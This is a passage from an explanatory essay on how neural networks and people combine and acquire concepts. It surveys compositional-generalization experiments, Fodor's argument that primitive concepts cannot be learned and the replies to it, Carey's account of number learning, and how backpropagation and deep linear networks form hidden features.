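Here x is the input and Ω is a set of output weights that all the tasks share. The learner receives x and a description of the task and must produce f(x). The test uses combinations of modules that never occurred in training.

Doubling the number of modules from 16 to 32 raises the number of three-module combinations from 560 to 4,960, so a learner that memorised every combination would need about nine times the capacity. Redhardt and colleagues prove that a much smaller network can come within an error ε of every task in the family. The number of units it needs grows no faster than 1/√ε + M, where M is the number of modules, so doubling the modules at most doubles the network.

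The proof does not guarantee that training will find this solution, but in the experiments, larger networks and more training tasks improved performance on new combinations. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. With 16 modules and up to 3 per task, the networks' outputs accounted for 95 to 100 percent of the variation in the correct answers on new combinations. This was true whether the task description listed the modules, named them in a sentence, or only gave examples of inputs and outputs.

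The training data had to include every module, and no group of modules could appear only with its own members. Suppose module A always appears with B, and C with D. Redhardt and colleagues prove that different sets of modules can then fit the training data equally well but disagree about A combined with C, so no learner could tell from the data which set was right.

Performance also fell noticeably when some modules were rare, though a few very common modules did no harm. A network can memorise the few examples of a rare module without learning how that module combines with others. This suggests that models trained on text and images from the internet need many examples of a concept, in varied combinations, to learn how to combine it with others.

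Work on images supports the point about variety. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the amount of data, the number of categories and the share of combinations included in training. When variety was limited, accuracy dropped by 27 to 95 percent on unseen combinations, and more images of the same combinations did not solve the problem. More categories helped, even with the same total number of images. Two widely used vision models, DINO and CLIP, did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect.

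*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) reports a similar effect in robots that learned to follow commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun. The robots trained on a third of the possible commands. With 6 verbs, 6 adjectives and 5 nouns, they trained on 60 commands and succeeded on 85.1 percent of the unpractised ones. With 4 verbs, 4 adjectives and 3 nouns, they trained on 16 commands and succeeded on 29 percent of the unpractised ones. Because the robots with fewer words also had fewer training examples, either difference could explain the result.

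### Do failing networks lack the parts?

Redhardt and colleagues also trained a linear probe to predict, from a network's hidden activations, which modules the current task used. The better a network handled new combinations, the more accurate the probe was. This was clearest when the task description listed the modules outright. Every network then received the parts already separated, but those that generalized badly had lost this information by their deeper layers. So a network has to keep the parts available, not just receive them separately.

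The same relationship held in four image generators. Each was asked to draw unusual scenes, such as a panda with melons for eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt, and another AI model judged whether the picture contained the right elements. A probe measured how well those elements could be read from the generator's activations. Across 27 types of request, the probe's accuracy accounted for 49 to 76 percent of the variation in success, depending on the generator. These are correlations, so they don't show that separating the parts better would fix the failures. Some requests may be harder both to represent and to draw.

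Composition can also appear suddenly during training. Redhardt and colleagues cite experiments on synthetic images in which this happened because the success rate on combinations depended on the product of the success rates on several separate abilities. For example, if a generator gets shape, colour and size right independently, each with probability p, it gets all three right with probability p³. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the success rate for all three rises from about 13 percent to 73 percent. A model can therefore score low on combinations even after considerable progress on the parts.

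### Language models

Language models now solve some problems that no person has solved, but *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) still describes them as unreliable at combining familiar steps to solve new problems. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) measured this ability in Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model. The model had to chain two operations, and a task counted as solved if any of 64 attempts was correct. It solved no tasks without training examples of two-step chains and 33.6 percent with 250 examples. It solved 60 percent of the tasks with "downscale" as the outer operation but none of those with "crop".

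The strongest recent results come from helping the model combine concepts. Zhang and colleagues used a harness, which is software that controls what text a language model sees and carries out the model's instructions. Their harness, called a Recursive Language Model, keeps a long document outside the model and lets the model write code to divide it up. For instance, to count the questions of some type in a very long list, the model can write a loop that sends short batches to copies of itself and adds up their answers, and the same loop works on a longer list.

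After training only on short tasks, a model with this harness could handle tasks 2 to 64 times as long. The model alone improved less. The skill also carried over to new subjects with a similar structure, for example from finding texts with a similar writing style to finding similar mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to each call giving the model a short, familiar kind of input, even when the whole task is new.

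Fodor and Pylyshyn might have taken this result as support for their view. The model determines how to split the problem, but a conventional program stores the pieces and recombines them, and that program is the kind of rule-governed symbol system they had in mind.

### New meanings for familiar words

A language model can also learn a new role for a word from its prompt, without any change to its weights. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed familiar words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a grid. They took a random walk from neighbour to neighbour and gave the resulting list of words to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The prompt never mentioned the grid, but the model could continue the list correctly only by choosing a neighbour of the last word.

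As the list grew, the model's activations for the words rearranged themselves to match the grid. Park and colleagues measured this with a quantity called the Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar activations. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to climb steeply, which suggests the model needed the map to predict well. Copying earlier word pairs from the prompt could not explain how accuracy rose.

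The old meanings remained. In a version with the words on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as expected for two fruits. By layer 26 they were on opposite sides, matching their positions on the ring. The researchers also shuffled the days of the week around a ring. Language models normally represent the days in a circle in calendar order, and this circle was still visible in the two directions along which the activations varied most. The shuffled order appeared in the next two directions, and the model still followed it when the prompt was long enough.

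The researchers drew the map in this experiment at random, so it was almost certainly absent from the model's training text. But a concept should guide behaviour in more than one context, and Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* that such maps often don't. After the walk, their prompts gave examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two steps below it, and asked the model to apply the rule to another word. On a 4 × 4 grid, open-weight models got about 40 percent right. Some of them scored above 75 percent on the same grid when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so the rule was not the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" if a researcher can decode it but it does not causally affect the model's response.

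They also tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Both models had some success when the words lay along a line, but failed almost completely on grids. Newer models have since overtaken both, so these scores are weak evidence of how the best systems of late 2026 would perform.

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, made the maps more useful by showing the model complete worked examples from other grids, with the words in different places, before the question. This improved the predictions of nine models from seven families. Probes could recover the map of the current grid equally well with and without the examples, but the examples shifted the map to different directions in activation space.

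To check whether the models used the map, Matsutani and colleagues erased it:

h ← h − Π(h − h̄)

In this formula, h is the activation for one word, h̄ is the average over all the words, and Π keeps only the part that lies in the map's directions. After the change, every word has the same position on the map. Relative to erasing random directions, this hurt performance more when the prompt contained worked examples, so the models relied on the map more in that case. The examples also improved performance in a simpler way, by helping the models rule out some answers. Even so, the result shows that a network can fail at a task while representing the concept the task requires. A meaning learned from the prompt lasts only as long as the prompt, unlike a new word trained into the model.

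### Combining unrelated ideas

The tests described so far have correct answers. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* uses open-ended tasks to test what Boden calls combinational creativity. It gave 35 language models and 75 people three kinds of task, each based on a pair of unrelated things. An association links the pair through a chain of facts. One model linked radio to the Milky Way through the song "Vincent", Vincent van Gogh and his painting *The Starry Night*. An analogy matches the relations within one thing to those within the other. One model compared barnacles on a whale's skin to dust mites on a mattress, then adapted the vacuum cleaner into a drone that grooms whales. A blend starts from an abstract description that fits both things and uses it to invent something with properties of each.

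| Task | Valid answers from language models | Valid answers from people |
|---|---|---|
| Association | 59.0% | 22.1% |
| Analogy | 53.4% | 32.9% |
| Blending | 43.4% | 12.8% |

The gap probably overstates the models' advantage in creativity. An association counted as valid only if every link was factually true, which favours models that have learned a great many facts, and skipped questions scored zero. The people were online volunteers, not working scientists or artists. Other AI models judged the answers, and on analogies and blends, even when these AI judges were unanimous, they agreed with human judges only 75 percent of the time.

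The blending results are the most relevant to new concepts, because a blend requires an abstraction found in neither thing alone. Models found a valid shared description only 43.4 percent of the time, but when they did, they produced a coherent invention 97.1 percent of the time. For photosynthesis and bread, one leading model proposed a porous carbohydrate structure whose air pockets come from living gas exchange, which describes bread but not photosynthesis. Another proposed an activating agent that makes an inert substance rise into a structured, energy-rich product, which the judges accepted as a description of both.

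About one in five inventions also shared at least two properties with a different model's invention for the same pair. The proportion was 37.3 percent for blends and 2.6 percent for analogies.

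## Fodor's argument that no one can learn a new basic concept

Even a learner that is good at combining concepts needs basic ones to start from, and Jerry Fodor, who co-developed the systematicity challenge, argued that nobody can learn those. A basic concept, or primitive, has no other concepts as parts. PURPLE ACCORDION is complex because it contains PURPLE and ACCORDION, while PURPLE is basic if it contains no simpler concepts. Fodor wrote about people, but his argument applies to anything that learns by choosing among a fixed set of possibilities, as a neural network seems to do.

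### The argument in five steps

1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses about what it applies to and testing them against experience.
2. A learner can test a hypothesis only if it can already represent what the hypothesis states.
3. The correct hypothesis states what the concept applies to, so it must contain the concept or something with the same content.
4. Nothing built from other concepts has the same content as a basic concept, so the correct hypothesis about a basic concept must contain that concept itself.
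5. A learner who can test this hypothesis therefore already has the concept, and did not get it by testing.

Psychologists' experiments on concept learning illustrate the problem. Participants see objects of different sizes, colours and shapes, and have to work out what a made-up word means. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, give the example of a "dax", which is anything small or red. The learner starts with concepts such as SMALL, RED and CIRCLE, joins them with "and", "or" and "not", and looks for a combination that fits. In one common model, the learner gives each hypothesis h a probability P(h) in advance and then updates it on the data d:

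P(h | d) = P(d | h) · P(h) / P(d)

If P(h) is 0, the left side is also 0, whatever the data, so the learner can never come to believe a hypothesis that was left out at the start. Fodor concluded that these experiments show people changing their beliefs about concepts they already have.

Combining primitives can still take a learner a long way. From CAUSE, GO and UP, it can build a concept of lifting:

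LIFT(x, y) = CAUSE(x, GO(y, UP))

A learner can define "x lifts y" as "x causes y to go up." But it could express this definition from the start, and it cannot learn a concept that no combination of its primitives expresses.

### What Fodor claimed in 1975, 1981 and 2008

Fodor changed his conclusion twice. In 1975 he mainly argued that people think in a language-like system of internal symbols, which he called the language of thought. He added that nobody can learn a language with more expressive power (the range of things it can represent) than one they already have. Rule and Piantadosi compare this to programming in Python, where no program lets the language express something it could not express before. Fodor accepted that people might acquire concepts in other ways, such as brain surgery or a knock on the head, but he did not count these as learning because the experience gives no evidence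 for what the person acquires. He left it unclear whether building a complex concept counts as learning one.

In the notorious 1981 version of the argument, Fodor claimed that nearly every concept with a single word for it is innate, including CARBURETOR. This required the further claim that almost all such concepts are basic, which he supported by citing failed attempts to define ordinary words. The exceptions were mostly technical concepts designed to have a definition, such as PRIME NUMBER. Experience could still "trigger" an innate concept, much as a switch turns on a light. Fodor allowed that people might learn complex concepts if the mind kept candidate concepts away from ordinary reasoning until evidence confirmed them. He also admitted, "I am not convinced myself."

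In 2008 Fodor still thought that most ordinary concepts are basic, but he decided that his argument did not need this claim. To learn GREEN OR TRIANGULAR by testing hypotheses, a person must consider the hypothesis that it applies to things that are green or triangular, and anyone who can consider that hypothesis already has the concept. By this reasoning, nobody can learn even a complex concept. But Margolis and Laurence (2011) point out in *Learning Matters* that Fodor also stopped insisting that unlearned concepts are innate. He proposed that a person first learns a stereotype, such as a rough picture of a typical dog, and that the brain then turns it into a concept by a purely biological process. On this view, oddly, experience plays a large part in how we get our concepts, yet we learn none of them.

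### Training as selection from a fixed space

Rule and Piantadosi note that the same argument covers deep networks. The architecture, meaning the arrangement of layers, units and connections, determines which weights the network has. Each setting θ of those weights makes it compute some function f_θ, so the architecture also fixes the set of functions the network could ever compute:

F = {f_θ : θ is a possible setting of the weights}

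Training starts at one setting and ends at another, and both belong to F from the beginning. For example, the two-input network that computes "exactly one" has nine adjustable numbers if every unit has its own constant. If a computer stores each number in 32 bits, there are 2²⁸⁸ possible settings, or about 5 × 10⁸⁶. Some of these settings make the network compute "exactly one" without any training, so on Fodor's reasoning, training only selects one of them.

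Training indeed cannot take a network outside F. A network without hidden units will never learn "exactly one", because no setting of its weights computes it. But Fodor's argument also requires the learner to represent the correct hypothesis before testing it, and a network trained by gradient descent does not do this. During training, the network computes only the function given by its current weights, and it stores no list of better functions to test. Training can measure a new function's error only after an earlier step has produced that function, and the size and direction of that step depend on the data.

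### Having a concept before the learning is over

Margolis and Laurence make a similar point about people. They imagine a dancer who missed the class on Maxwell's Rant, a Scottish country dance with eight moves. She watches her classmates and corrects her mistakes until only one gap remains in her knowledge of the sequence. Then she sees that the dancers "cast up" just before the last turn. She now knows what the full sequence must be, although she hasn't yet assembled the complete concept. The learning isn't circular, because she had the evidence before she had the concept.

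If she is instead unsure and watches once more to check, she has the complete concept before she confirms it. Margolis and Laurence answer that learning can take time and include both forming a concept and confirming it. Fodor's objection works only if the concept has to be acquired at the moment the learning ends.

They also describe learning that involves no hypothesis testing. Someone can acquire the concept BLACK SWAN by seeing a black swan for the first time, and a student can acquire VALID ARGUMENT from a teacher's explanation. A system that registers how often two properties occur together could automatically form a concept of things that have both. In each case a reliable process draws the relevant information from the environment, unlike a knock on the head. This counts heavily against the 2008 version of the argument. But in all these examples the learner builds a complex concept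 from concepts it already has, so Fodor could accept them and still deny that anyone learns a basic one.

### Shea's answer: units that carry information but represent nothing

In *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea uses neural networks to directly attack the claim about basic concepts. People who work on networks say that networks use distributed representations, which are patterns spread over many units. Shea begins with a question Fodor liked to ask them: what are the representations distributed over?

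Fodor considered two answers to the question of what a neural network's representations are distributed over, and found neither satisfactory. If they are distributed over neurons, the claim concerns only the hardware, which every theory of the mind needs. If they are distributed over other representations, the network builds new representations out of old ones, and that approach had failed to define ordinary words.

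Shea gives a third answer, that representations can be distributed over units that carry information without representing anything. His first example is a network that Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell built to classify colours. For each colour sample, an instrument measured the reflected light at 12 points of the spectrum. The researchers scaled each reading to a whole number from 0 to 255 and wrote it as eight binary digits, so 211 became 11010011 and the network had 12 × 8 = 96 inputs, each 0 or 1. A middle digit means little without the digits around it, and Shea concludes that only the group of eight represents a brightness. The first digit of each group may be an exception, because it is 1 exactly when the reading is 128 or more, and a later unit could use that fact alone. The last digit only distinguishes odd readings from even ones, which has no obvious use in classifying colours.

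Hidden layers provide a stronger example, and Shea uses those of NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained in 1987 to pronounce written English. The inputs were strings of letters, and the targets were phonemes, the separate sounds of speech. The patterns in the hidden layer formed no relevant groups before training. Training produced two groups, one for vowels and one for consonants, although the network's task was only to produce the right phonemes.

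To decide whether the hidden layer then *represents* vowels, Shea applies two theories of what gives a representation its content. On Fodor's own theory, an internal state represents vowels if it occurs when vowels are present and if its links to anything else depend on its link to vowels. In the trained network, the vowel pattern is also linked to the shapes of certain letters, but Shea argues that this link exists only because detecting vowels helped with pronunciation. On Shea's own theory, a state represents whatever condition it had to track for training to make the outputs correct. Both theories imply that the hidden layer represents vowels after training but not before.

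One objection is that the training targets supplied the concept. They labelled every vowel sound separately, so VOWEL can be defined by listing those labels and joining them with "or", which makes it a recombination of the label vocabulary. But NETtalk did not reach VOWEL by writing out such a list, and Fodor's argument is about how a learner gets a concept. A better objection is that the vowel and consonant groups might be a by-product of training that the output does not depend on. The output must depend on the hidden layer's activity, because that layer is the only route from letters to phonemes, but it could depend on finer differences than the one between vowels and consonants. Intervening on the vowel–consonant difference alone would settle whether the output depends on it.

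Shea traces Fodor's mistake to the assumption that any psychological account of how a new representation arises must make sense as reasoning from the content of old representations to the content of the new one. In NETtalk, single units and their correlations explain how VOWEL arose, while patterns across many units represent vowels. Fodor treated these two kinds of parts as the same.

Shea argues that acquiring a concept can count as learning even if nothing resembling reasoning produces it, using a theory of how infants come to recognise faces. Newborns already prefer to look at moving patterns arranged roughly like a face. This preference supplies examples to a second system, which learns to recognise particular people, such as a man called John. Even before learning, the light reaching the infant's eyes carries information about John, but the infant does not yet use it to respond to John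 in particular. The second system has to extract that information from many views of his face. If the infant instead had an innate concept of John that needed only a trigger, it would be a coincidence that meeting John triggered it.

### Expressive power in principle and in practice

Rule and Piantadosi object to Fodor's assumption that acquiring a new basic concept would have to let a mind express something it could not express before. Some minds cannot expand what they can express, for a reason unrelated to learning.

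A system is Turing-universal if, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. Even a very simple system can be Turing-universal. Rule 110 consists of a row of black and white cells and a table that gives each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The table has eight entries, one for each way to colour three cells black or white. With the right starting row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation.

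If concepts are computations and human minds are universal, meaning they can carry out any computation, then the mind can already express every possible concept. Neither learning nor a physical change to the brain, such as surgery or a head injury, could add to what it can express. Rule and Piantadosi conclude that acquiring a concept must consist in something other than gaining expressive power. They argue that minds are universal because people can learn and reason about universal systems such as Rule 110. A brain has a finite number of states, however, so it is universal only if we ignore its limits.

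Learning makes a difference when a mind has those limits. Suppose a mind can combine at most five symbols at once, so it cannot form a concept that takes six. If it groups three of the symbols under one new symbol and the other three under another, it can express the concept with two symbols. Psychologists call this chunking. A chunk can hold 5 basic symbols, five such chunks hold 25, and five chunks of that larger kind hold 125. Chunking lets this mind think things it could not think before, but a mind with unlimited memory would gain nothing from it, since it could already write out all 125 symbols.

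Fodor knew that limits on memory matter in practice, but he thought them theoretically uninteresting and argued about minds without them. His conclusion depends on that choice, because it holds for a mind with unlimited memory and limited primitives. Rule and Piantadosi think real people are the reverse. Chunking does not produce concepts that are new in every sense, though, because we can still define each one as a combination of the original symbols, however long the definition.

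Unlike Rule 110, networks with a fixed number of layers perform a fixed number of steps and are not universal. The 1975 claim is correct for these networks. Some functions lie outside F, and training will never reach them.

Rule and Piantadosi also reject the 1981 claim that most concepts have no internal structure. A concept may have no definition in terms of other concepts and yet consist of simpler computations that aren't concepts, just as a text file consists of bits rather than smaller text files. This would explain why ordinary words are so hard to define, since the real parts have no names. The argument is weaker than it looks for people, because the mind may not build a concept from simpler parts even if the concept can be described that way. There is less doubt that a trained network builds its representations from simpler parts, because researchers can inspect its weights and activations,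 and training produced the representations by adjusting those weights.

### How children learn to count

In *Bootstrapping & the Origin of Concepts*, Susan Carey (2004) uses the positive whole numbers as a detailed case of people acquiring concepts that go beyond the ones they already had. Infants have two ways of keeping track of quantity, and neither can represent exactly fifteen.

One system represents number approximately and distinguishes numbers by their ratio. Fei Xu and Elizabeth Spelke showed infants patterns of dots until they lost interest, then changed the number of dots. Infants noticed the change between 8 and 16 dots but not between 8 and 12. The other system keeps one mental symbol for each object and can track at most three. After watching an experimenter put three toys into a box, infants of 10 to 14 months reach in as though they expect exactly three. After watching four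 go in, they take out one or two and don't persist in looking for the rest.

Two-year-olds can recite "one, two, three, four, five" without knowing what most of the words mean. They hand over one penny when asked for one, but grab a handful when asked for two or five. About six to nine months later they understand "two", and some months after that, "three". Then they suddenly grasp how counting works and can apply the rest of the list. If children at this stage hand over the wrong number, they count and correct it in the right direction. Children at earlier stages nearly always add more, even when they have just counted too many.

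Carey calls the process behind this leap bootstrapping. The child first learns the number words as a meaningless sequence, like "eeny, meeny, miney, mo". These words act as placeholders. The child learns the first three in much the same way as other words for quantity, such as "a" and "some". Then comes what Carey calls a "wild analogy": going one step along the list is like adding one object to a set. From this the child infers a general rule:

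If a number word refers to sets of n things, the next word refers to sets of n + 1 things.

Evidence from other languages fits the claim about the first number words. Chinese and Japanese do not distinguish singular from plural as English does, and children learning them understand "one" several months later than children learning English, although they learn to recite the number list just as early. Spelke (2017), in *Core Knowledge, Language, and Number*, gives grammar an even larger role. She suggests that children discover the numbers by learning nouns, number words and the rules for combining them, and she denies that counting is central.

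### Does bootstrapping presuppose the numbers?

Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006) argue in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap* that Carey's rule cannot give a child the concept of number. They imagine three-year-old twins, Fran and Jan, who can both count to nine, understand the first three number words and have inferred the rule. Fran goes on to learn ordinary counting, but a parent teaches Jan a system that starts again after nine, so she calls ten cookies "none" and both eleven and twenty-one cookies "one". Jan follows the rule as faithfully as Fran does, moving to the next word whenever someone adds a cookie. But her system has only ten numbers, which repeat in a cycle like the hours on a clock.

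The phrase "the next word" is the problem, because a child who has memorised the list only up to nine has no word after "nine". The rule leads to the whole numbers only if the child already knows how to continue the list without repeating or stopping. Rips and colleagues say that a child who knows this does not need the rule. They also deny that this is only the familiar problem that any data fit many generalisations. Neither twin knows either number system when inferring the rule, so the twins are not choosing between the two.

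Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, replied with a working computer model. The model begins with simple operations: testing whether a set has one, two or three members, taking a member out, and the ordinary logical operations. It combines these into short programs and prefers programs that are simple and fit the words it hears. The program for counting amounts to this:

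count(S) = "one" if S has one member; otherwise, the word after count(S with one member removed)

To count three cookies, the program removes one and counts the remaining two, which it does by removing another and counting the last as "one". It then moves two places along the list to "three". The model goes through the same stages as children, then suddenly learns the rest of its number words after "three" or "four". It can also learn circular systems like Jan's if the data support them, so it doesn't need the ordinary numbers built in to find them.

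This answers Rips and colleagues well but Fodor poorly. The model found its counting program by searching through combinations of operations it had from the start, so it could express the program before it learned anything. Carey's account also depends on a rich starting point. Carey (2008) replies to a later paper by the same critics in *Math Schemata and the Origins of Number Representations*. She agrees with much of what they say and denies that the infants' two systems for quantity are the only innate machinery involved.

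For this reason the philosopher Georges Rey sides with Fodor. He argues that children already have the ability to express the numbers, and that bootstrapping only makes these concepts available for use. Carey answered that this notion of possession is "unproblematic, but empty", because everyone agrees that a child who acquires a concept was able to acquire it.

### Possible for the architecture, or possessed?

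Rule and Piantadosi replace the yes-or-no question with a measure. Let T(c) be the total information needed to specify a concept c, and R(c) the information that a learner must still get from outside before it can represent c. The degree to which the learner possesses c is

T(c) − R(c)

They illustrate the measure with word processors, each of which can produce the text of *The Hobbit*. The novel contains about 587,000 bits of information, and with an ordinary word processor the typist must supply all of them. Others have buttons that insert a sentence, a chapter or the whole book, but the buttons have no labels, so the user must supply the order. Ordering the 19 chapters takes log₂(19!), or about 57 bits.

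| Word processor | Information the user must supply | Share of the text it possesses |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard only | about 587,000 bits | almost 0% |
| A button for each of 4,850 sentences | about 52,400 bits | 91% |
| A button for each of 19 chapters | about 57 bits | over 99.9% |
| One button for the whole book | almost none | almost 100% |

(Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316 bits and 94 percent for the sentence buttons, but they used the natural logarithm instead of base 2.) All four programs can produce the same texts, so they have the same expressive power. They differ only in how much of the book is built into them.

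If a learner's existing ideas make c harder to learn, R(c) can be larger than T(c), which makes possession negative. Rule and Piantadosi suggest that our everyday sense of space and time may make relativity harder to learn. If no amount of information would let a learner form c, R(c) is infinite.

The measure also makes learning a concept harder to distinguish from changing one's beliefs. In a probabilistic learner, picking out a hypothesis of probability p takes −log₂ p bits. If evidence raises its probability from 1/1024 to 1/2, the number of bits falls from 10 to 1, so by this measure the learner possesses the concept more fully. This is the weakest part of the proposal. Fodor would say that the learner could consider the hypothesis all along and has only become more ready to use it. It also seems strange that merely thinking about unicorns more often should give someone more of the concept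 UNICORN. The measure is more convincing where the learner had no usable representation. Nobody has measured T and R for an ordinary human concept.

A network clearly does not possess a concept just because its architecture makes that concept possible. Two copies of NETtalk, one trained and one with random weights, have the same architecture, so the same functions are possible for both. If possibility were enough, the untrained copy would already possess VOWEL and every other category that training could give it. But it cannot pronounce a word, and its hidden layer does not separate vowels from consonants. It lacks both a reusable representation that guides its behaviour and the information that the trained copy gained from the examples.

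Alan Turing considered this puzzle in 1950, long before Fodor. He wrote that a learning machine seems paradoxical because fixed rules must determine everything it will ever do. His answer was that learning changes only less ambitious rules, which hold temporarily. In a modern network, the architecture and training procedure stay fixed while the weights change.

Fodor was right that every learner starts with something and that none can go beyond what its architecture and way of learning allow. But this limit is the set of functions the learner can acquire, which has no particular connection with the words or labels people supply. A network trained with labels only for phonemes is not restricted to combinations of phoneme concepts, because its weights can come to group the inputs in ways nobody named.

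## How training creates features the network did not start with

Fodor claimed that learning only selects among things a learner can already represent. NETtalk's vowel group counts against this, but it doesn't show how errors at the output can produce a group that nobody named. Researchers have worked out this process in detail for some small networks, and for the simplest ones they can calculate which features will form and when.

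### From an output error to a hidden feature

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a network on two invented family trees, one English and one Italian. Each tree has 12 people in the same arrangement over three generations, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. Together the trees give 104 facts, such as who Colin's aunts are.

To ask that question, Hinton switched on Colin's unit, one of 24 input units for people, and the "aunt" unit, one of 12 for relationships. The network then had to switch on the output units for Jennifer and Margaret. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input made Colin no more similar to his sister than to an Italian grandfather. The signal from the 24 person units had to pass through a layer of only six hidden units, which started with small random weights.

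Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, describe the same network and the training procedure, called backpropagation. Let xⱼ be the total weighted input to unit j, and yⱼ its activity, which a smooth curve keeps between 0 and 1. If dⱼ is the desired activity, the error is E = ½ Σ (yⱼ − dⱼ)². The procedure then works backwards:

1. For each output unit, find how the error changes with its total input: ∂E/∂xⱼ = (yⱼ − dⱼ) · yⱼ(1 − yⱼ).
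2. For each hidden unit i in the layer below, add up its effects through its outgoing weights: ∂E/∂yᵢ = Σ wⱼᵢ · ∂E/∂xⱼ.
3. Multiply by yᵢ(1 − yᵢ) to get ∂E/∂xᵢ, and repeat for the next layer down.
4. Change each weight in proportion to −∂E/∂wⱼᵢ, where ∂E/∂wⱼᵢ = yᵢ · ∂E/∂xⱼ.

Suppose Jennifer's output unit has an activity of 0.4 when it should have 1, and her husband Charles's has 0.5 when it should have 0. Step 1 gives −0.144 for Jennifer and 0.125 for Charles. If a hidden unit has a weight of 0.2 to Jennifer and −0.1 to Charles, step 2 gives (0.2 × −0.144) + (−0.1 × 0.125), or about −0.041. The result is negative, so more activity in the hidden unit would reduce the error, and training adjusts the unit's incoming weights to make it more active for this question. The procedure calculates which way the hidden unit's activity should move without anyone having set a target for it.

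Colin and Charlotte have the same parents, aunts and uncles, so many questions about them have the same answers. The corrections therefore tend to push their weights in similar directions. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts, one of the six hidden units encoded a person's generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation. Another encoded the branch of the family. A third separated the English from the Italians, but most of the others ignored nationality, so counterparts in the two families had similar representations.

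None of the six units encoded the person's sex. Hinton attributed this to the choice of relationships, which already determine the sex of the answer (an aunt, for example, is always a woman). He thought that a relationship such as "spouse" would have made the network more likely to encode sex. Training therefore produced features that helped with the task, and sex was not one of them.

Hinton tested the network on the four facts he had held out. It got all four right in one run and three in another, which started from different random weights. This is a tiny test, but simple correlations between people and answers would have favored wrong answers, since the held-out pairs never occurred together in training. Large weights are also some evidence that the network used the features. Hinton shrank each weight by 0.2 percent after every update, a technique called weight decay, so a weight could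 stay large only if it kept reducing the error.

Even before training, a probe could classify people by generation from the inputs, by learning a separate weight for each person. But it could not classify anyone missing from its own examples, because nothing in the inputs marks that person as similar to anyone else. Training gives people of the same generation a shared feature, similar activity on one hidden unit, so a probe trained on some of them should work for others.

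### Why broad distinctions come first

The family-tree network is too complicated to solve exactly. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied a simpler kind, the deep linear network, which has hidden layers but no curves. With one hidden layer, its output is

ŷ = W²W¹x

where W¹ and W² are the grids of weights in the two layers. A network with no hidden layer could compute the same function, because the two grids multiply into one. But the hidden layer changes the course of training.

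One of their examples contains a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. In a slightly larger version of it, all four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. The network receives an item and must give its properties. These can be written as a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each property and a column for each item. Apart from a constant factor, this table is the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs.

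The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into independent patterns, or modes:

Σ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each mode, v gives every item a position on some dimension, u gives the properties that go with that dimension, and s is the mode's strength. The example has four modes:

| Mode | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Strength s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.65 |
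| Animal or plant | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.73 |
| Bird or fish | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tree or flower | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 |

Saxe and colleagues prove that if the weights start small and the inputs are uncorrelated, the network learns each mode separately. The amount learned, a, grows from a small starting value a⁰ towards s:

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a⁰)

t is the training time, and τ is a constant that is larger when the learning steps are smaller. The formula describes an S-shaped curve. Growth starts slowly because each layer's corrections pass through the other layer's weights, which are also small at first. As one layer's weights grow, the other's grow faster, and this happens sooner for a stronger mode. The time needed to learn a mode is roughly proportional to 1/s.

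With a⁰ = 0.001, the formula gives the following progress:

| Time t/τ | Animal or plant | Bird or fish | Either one, without a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 63% |
| 2 | 37% | 5% | 86% |
| 3 | 95% | 29% | 95% |
| 4 | over 99% | 75% | 98% |
| 5 | over 99% | 96% | 99% |

With a hidden layer, the network learns the broad distinction well before the fine one, whereas without one it learns both at the same rate. An item's hidden activity along each mode is √a · v, so for a while the canary and the salmon have similar representations that differ sharply from those of the plants. Saxe and colleagues cite an earlier, non-linear network that separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items.

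The delay also produces temporary mistakes. At t/τ = 2.5, the network's prediction that salmon can fly reaches about 0.38, though no salmon in the training data can fly. The first two modes contribute up to 0.25 each, because one of the two animals flies, and the bird-or-fish mode eventually cancels this by subtracting 0.5. Saxe and colleagues compare this mistake to children's belief that worms have bones.

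In the example, "moves" already picks out the animals, so a label with the right membership was available. A harder case has 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and three hidden categories. Members of a category are only more likely to have its typical properties, so no single property defines it. The network still found all three. Whether it can learn a category depends on the category's coherence:

C = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) · KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f)

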